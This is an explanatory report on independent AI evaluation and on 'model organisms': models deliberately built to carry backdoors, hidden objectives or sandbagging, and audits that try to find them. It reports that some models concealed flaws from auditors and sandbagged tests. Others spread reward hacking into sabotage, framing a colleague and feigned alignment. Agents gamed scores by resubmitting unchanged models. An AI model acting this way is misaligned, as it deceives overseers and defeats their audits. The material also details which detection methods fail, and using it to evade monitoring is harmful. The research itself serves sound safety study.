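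An evaluator's own tests can sometimes make up for a weak report. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were worded. The summary also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because its own evaluations, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

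Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They had private evidence from about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

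Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and described it as "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. Both versions can be accurate, but a reader of the public one would be much more confident that the figure was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

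### Why developers limit access

Anthropic says it does not publish everything that bears on safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and have them publish reasoned conclusions.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern, because competitors could use a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research, but readers would need the same details to check METR's estimate. METR could still say that the evidence was missing and list much of what it couldn't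 discuss. Earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it had also judged Anthropic's redactions in five passages against its own criteria.

Developers have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than inspecting its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also argue that a company can guard against theft by letting auditors run any analysis on the weights through an interface that prevents copying, or by having them work in a secure room. Legal agreements can cover the remaining risks, as they do for audits in other industries. These measures reduce the risk that careless auditors will leak secrets, but they don't determine what auditors may tell the public.

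When the evidence stays private, readers have to rely on the evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks they shouldn't, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to people at AI companies, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR itself had disclosed the social ties. It took no payment from Anthropic for the research-speed assessment, apart from free use of the models, and it has published criticisms of the company that a captive reviewer would be unlikely to make. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced the new terms, which gave up its veto over publication. The objection about authority still applies, because Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

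Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the October announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team could rerun most of CAISI's public tests on DeepSeek V4 right away, but it would need Anthropic's permission to repeat METR's work there.

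## Do models built to misbehave predict hidden misbehaviour in others?

An evaluator who gets a frontier model's weights needs to know whether the available methods would find a hidden flaw in them. Trying the methods on that model can't answer this. If a search finds nothing, the model may be sound or the search may be poor, and the evaluator has no known answer to check the result against. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives this as a reason for planting flaws, because the truth about naturally arising misbehaviour is often unknown.

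Researchers therefore build a surrogate with a known flaw, which they call a model organism, after the animals that biologists study to learn about other species. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) point out in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the analogy is imperfect, because biologists can examine the species they ultimately care about, while AI researchers want to learn about a dangerous future model and nobody knows what it will look like.

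The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Choose a flaw, such as secretly favouring one country.
2. Fine-tune an ordinary model on conversations that demonstrate the flaw, or on invented documents that describe it.
3. Check that the model now misbehaves, and that it otherwise works normally.
4. Train it not to admit the flaw.
5. Give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is.

If the auditors find the flaw in six out of ten such models, the builders have measured how well those auditors find that kind of flaw when it is planted in that way. The figure applies to a naturally flawed model only if its flaw leaves similar clues. An army that had captured a recogniser's weights could test its own engineers in the same way, by training a recogniser to ignore trucks with red roofs and seeing whether the engineers noticed.

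### Sleeper agents and a hidden objective

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors and called them sleeper agents, because the models behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the input. The researchers then gave them standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which targets bad behaviour that testers manage to provoke. Sometimes adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the backdoor more effectively.

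This shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how often backdoors arise or how durable other planted flaws are. Researchers have removed some planted flaws just by training the model to talk like a pirate. Anyone testing a fix should therefore also try irrelevant training as a comparison.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective instead of showing a single behaviour. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only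 query the model, and failed. This is consistent with the argument that auditors need deeper access, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have failed for other reasons.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the same documents. They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and replaced reinforcement learning with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Two query methods that had worked on the original model failed on the replica. On the original, getting the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and getting it to continue a description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4 per cent. On the replica, both rates fell to nearly zero after the concealment training. Although the two models had the same hidden objective,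 a tester who had tried these methods on only one would have been wrong about how well they worked on the other.

### Fifty-six models with a secret

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They deliberately varied the training across the four versions with each flaw. They trained two on demonstrations and two on documents, then gave one model in each pair a stronger form of concealment training than the other.

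An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model sixteen times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many chances for the model to write the user's message | 53.2% |
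| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second AI to write a wide range of inputs, and none needs access to the weights. When the agent had to write those inputs itself, the same methods did no better than chat. Honesty steering made results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

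Success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2 per cent on models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. The best tool reached 86.6 per cent on the first group. On the second, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

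The difference matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and uses a method that raises no false alarms and finds a share $d$ of real flaws. After an unsuccessful search, the chance of a flaw is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8}$$

If $d$ is 0.87, the chance falls to 3 per cent. If $d$ is 0.22, it falls to 16 per cent, so the audit barely changes the estimate. Both values of $d$ come from planted flaws, and $d$ could be different for a flaw that arose naturally.

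### Accusing innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, and the agent's instructions tell it to look for one. Real auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a more realistic game at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, and the other three were innocent but had some odd, harmless habits.

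The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the other three. In a second phase they could also train the models, and after another 80 person-hours they got two of the five right. The first score shows that the methods weren't reliable, but it doesn't prove that they were worse than guessing, because someone flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19 per cent of the time.

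Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to make both sandbagging models show their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. A developer who only wants to measure a model's full ability can use this method without knowing whether the model is sandbagging.

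### One flaw, seven ways to train it

A flaw that shows up more often is easier to find, which could explain some of AuditBench's differences. To control for this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained three harmless quirks into small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training until the resulting models showed it about equally often.

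The versions still differed greatly in how easily tools could detect the quirk from the model's internal activity. In one method, the researchers repeated a stage of the developer's training with the quirk mixed into the data, which is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident. A tool that describes internal activity in words identified the quirk in these versions 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent across all the directly trained models.

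Distillation also made quirks harder to find. When a clean model learned a quirk from a flawed model's answers, the tool's success rate averaged 16.3 per cent. The researchers used different base models for teacher and student to avoid subliminal learning. They suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that distillation doesn't pass on.

Changing the order of the training data made little difference to the results, but the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk. Their tools seldom found that quirk in any version, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The ranking of the seven methods varied with the quirk, tool and base model, so a developer can't pick the hardest method once and use it for every test.

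Planted flaws can also leave clues that real ones wouldn't. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined smaller AuditBench models trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Of their 18,584 responses, 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of those responses, 41 per cent came after prompts that had nothing to do with AI. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the benchmark's main results came from the larger Llama models. But another group commented that a tool designed to bring out such leaks finds 73 per cent of AuditBench's flaws, more than any tool in the original study. If so, AuditBench partly measures how well an auditor can spot leftover training text.

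Fine-tuning may damage a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published organisms by a gentler method. A tool that translates internal activity into words then did better on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. So damage can make a flaw harder to find as well as easier. In a second set of 163 models with planted medical biases, the effect depended on the bias. Better chat ability went with fewer internal clues in models biased by patients' gender (a correlation of −0.40), while more medical knowledge went with more clues in models biased by race (0.49).

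Wang and colleagues limit the damage by averaging the flawed model's weights, $W_1$, with the weights it started from, $W_0$:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1$$

One model's bias about patients' age was as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, while its medical accuracy moved back towards normal as $q$ fell. At $q = 0.6$ the bias dropped below the study's threshold. Averaging makes a model organism behave more like an ordinary model, but the flaw's origin is still artificial.

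### Flaws that arose during reinforcement learning

Reward hacking is cheating on a training task, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share their developers' aims. The researchers had told the models about possible cheats, through prompts or invented documents, so the experiment wasn't entirely natural. But they hadn't trained the models to misbehave in these other ways.

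Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. This result correctly suggested that training a model to misbehave on a narrow task can make it misbehave elsewhere, but it was much less useful for predicting how far the misbehaviour would spread in any particular model.

Two groups repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment on open models. Golechha and colleagues used four models with 7 to 120 billion weights. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Both groups also tried a fix from Anthropic's study, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this case.

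| Study | Did misbehaviour spread after the model learned to cheat? | Did inoculation prompting help? |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Yes, consistently | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | In some models and tests | No measurable benefit |
| Jose and Stastny | Yes | Yes |

Chance seems to have affected how badly the models misbehaved. In one of Golechha and colleagues' tests, a model working for a trading firm can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. One version of the 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague 65 per cent of the time, while another that differed only in its random seed did so 39 per cent.

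*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training also worked at Anthropic. Inoculation prompting had mixed results, which shows that a fix that works on one model may not work on another, even if both acquired the same flaw in roughly the same way.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the reassuring message in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model appeared to accept this, describing reward hacking favourably when asked directly, when challenged in debate and when judging its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to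 0.36 for the five runs without them.

The researchers did succeed in using documents to link reward hacking with previously unrelated ethical views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations more reliably than they can override old ones. If so, model organisms built from documents could mislead anyone testing a fix, because their flaws are new associations and a real model's may be old.

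### From small models to large ones

Some fixes do carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked with flaws that ordinary open models already had, including deception, flattery of users' opinions and invented facts. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten such flaws in models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. For each flaw, the agents saw scores from several public benchmarks but not the test questions.

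If a model scores $b$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed this share of the gap:

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This is similar to training against several surrogates. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the improvement didn't generalise.

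The best methods reduced all ten failures, and models trained with them also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains remained when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Because each larger model went through the training itself, the results show that the methods also work on larger models, but not that a trained small model predicts the behaviour of a large one that hasn't had this training.

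The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed a training set of only about 2,400 examples, which raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 developed the data by testing it on that same early version, so the result doesn't show that a fix developed on a small model carries over to a larger one. The study covers only failures that people already know how to measure,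 and the researchers didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A model's size alone poorly predicts how a flaw will develop. When Golechha and colleagues gave all four models hints about the cheats, the largest learned to cheat but showed almost no increase in other misbehaviour. OpenAI had already safety-trained that model, which may matter more than its size.

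### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Many researchers suspect that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, because concentrated training on one subject leaves an obvious trace. The leaked documents support this, as does Szablewski and colleagues' finding that quirks became harder to detect when mixed into ordinary training. AuditBench warns that its models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely.

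Taylor and colleagues suspect that their own organisms are harder to catch than real sandbaggers would be. They trained the models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided on its own to hide an ability might reveal this in its reasoning, although it might also resist attempts to bring the ability out. *Three types of model organism* calls organisms like these "worst-case", in the hope that any method that works on them will also work on real models. It also lists AuditBench as worst-case, despite the warning from AuditBench's developers.

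Defenders of planted flaws correctly argue that an existence proof doesn't have to be realistic. One sleeper agent refutes the claim that safety training always removes backdoors, no matter who planted the backdoor. But a single case can't show how common the problem is, and an auditor's success with one model organism can't show that other models are free of it.

Another defence of planted flaws is that they set a useful minimum standard, because a method that fails on an easy case will also fail on a hard one. This assumes that the same cases are easy for every method, which can be tested with AuditBench. One of its flaws makes a model withhold information from users who might harm animals, and another makes it defer to users who are wrong. The table shows how many of 64 runs found each flaw.

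| Flaw | Chat only | With Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 | 37 |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 | 41 |

Judging by the chat results, the first flaw is easy to find and the second is hard. Petri did much worse than chat on the first but found the second more than twice as often. A tester who relied on the minimum standard would have wrongly expected, from the first result, that Petri would do badly on the second flaw too. Reading a model's reasoning could produce the same pattern, missing a sandbagger that learned its behaviour directly but catching one that planned in writing.

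The argument does work when a tester knows which clue a method uses and has good reason to think the real flaw produces less of it. If a tool that looks for leaked training text finds nothing in a model that leaks constantly, it won't succeed on a model that never leaks. Without that knowledge, a method's result on one organism is weak grounds for trusting or abandoning it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on organisms built in several different ways, with flaws that show up equally often.

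Golechha and colleagues have published models whose wider misbehaviour arose during reinforcement learning, and trying AuditBench's tools on them would be a more direct comparison. Nobody trained those models to deny what they do, so their flaws ought to be easier to find than AuditBench's. If the tools still did worse on them after allowing for how often each flaw appears, that would be good evidence that planting a flaw makes it easier to find.
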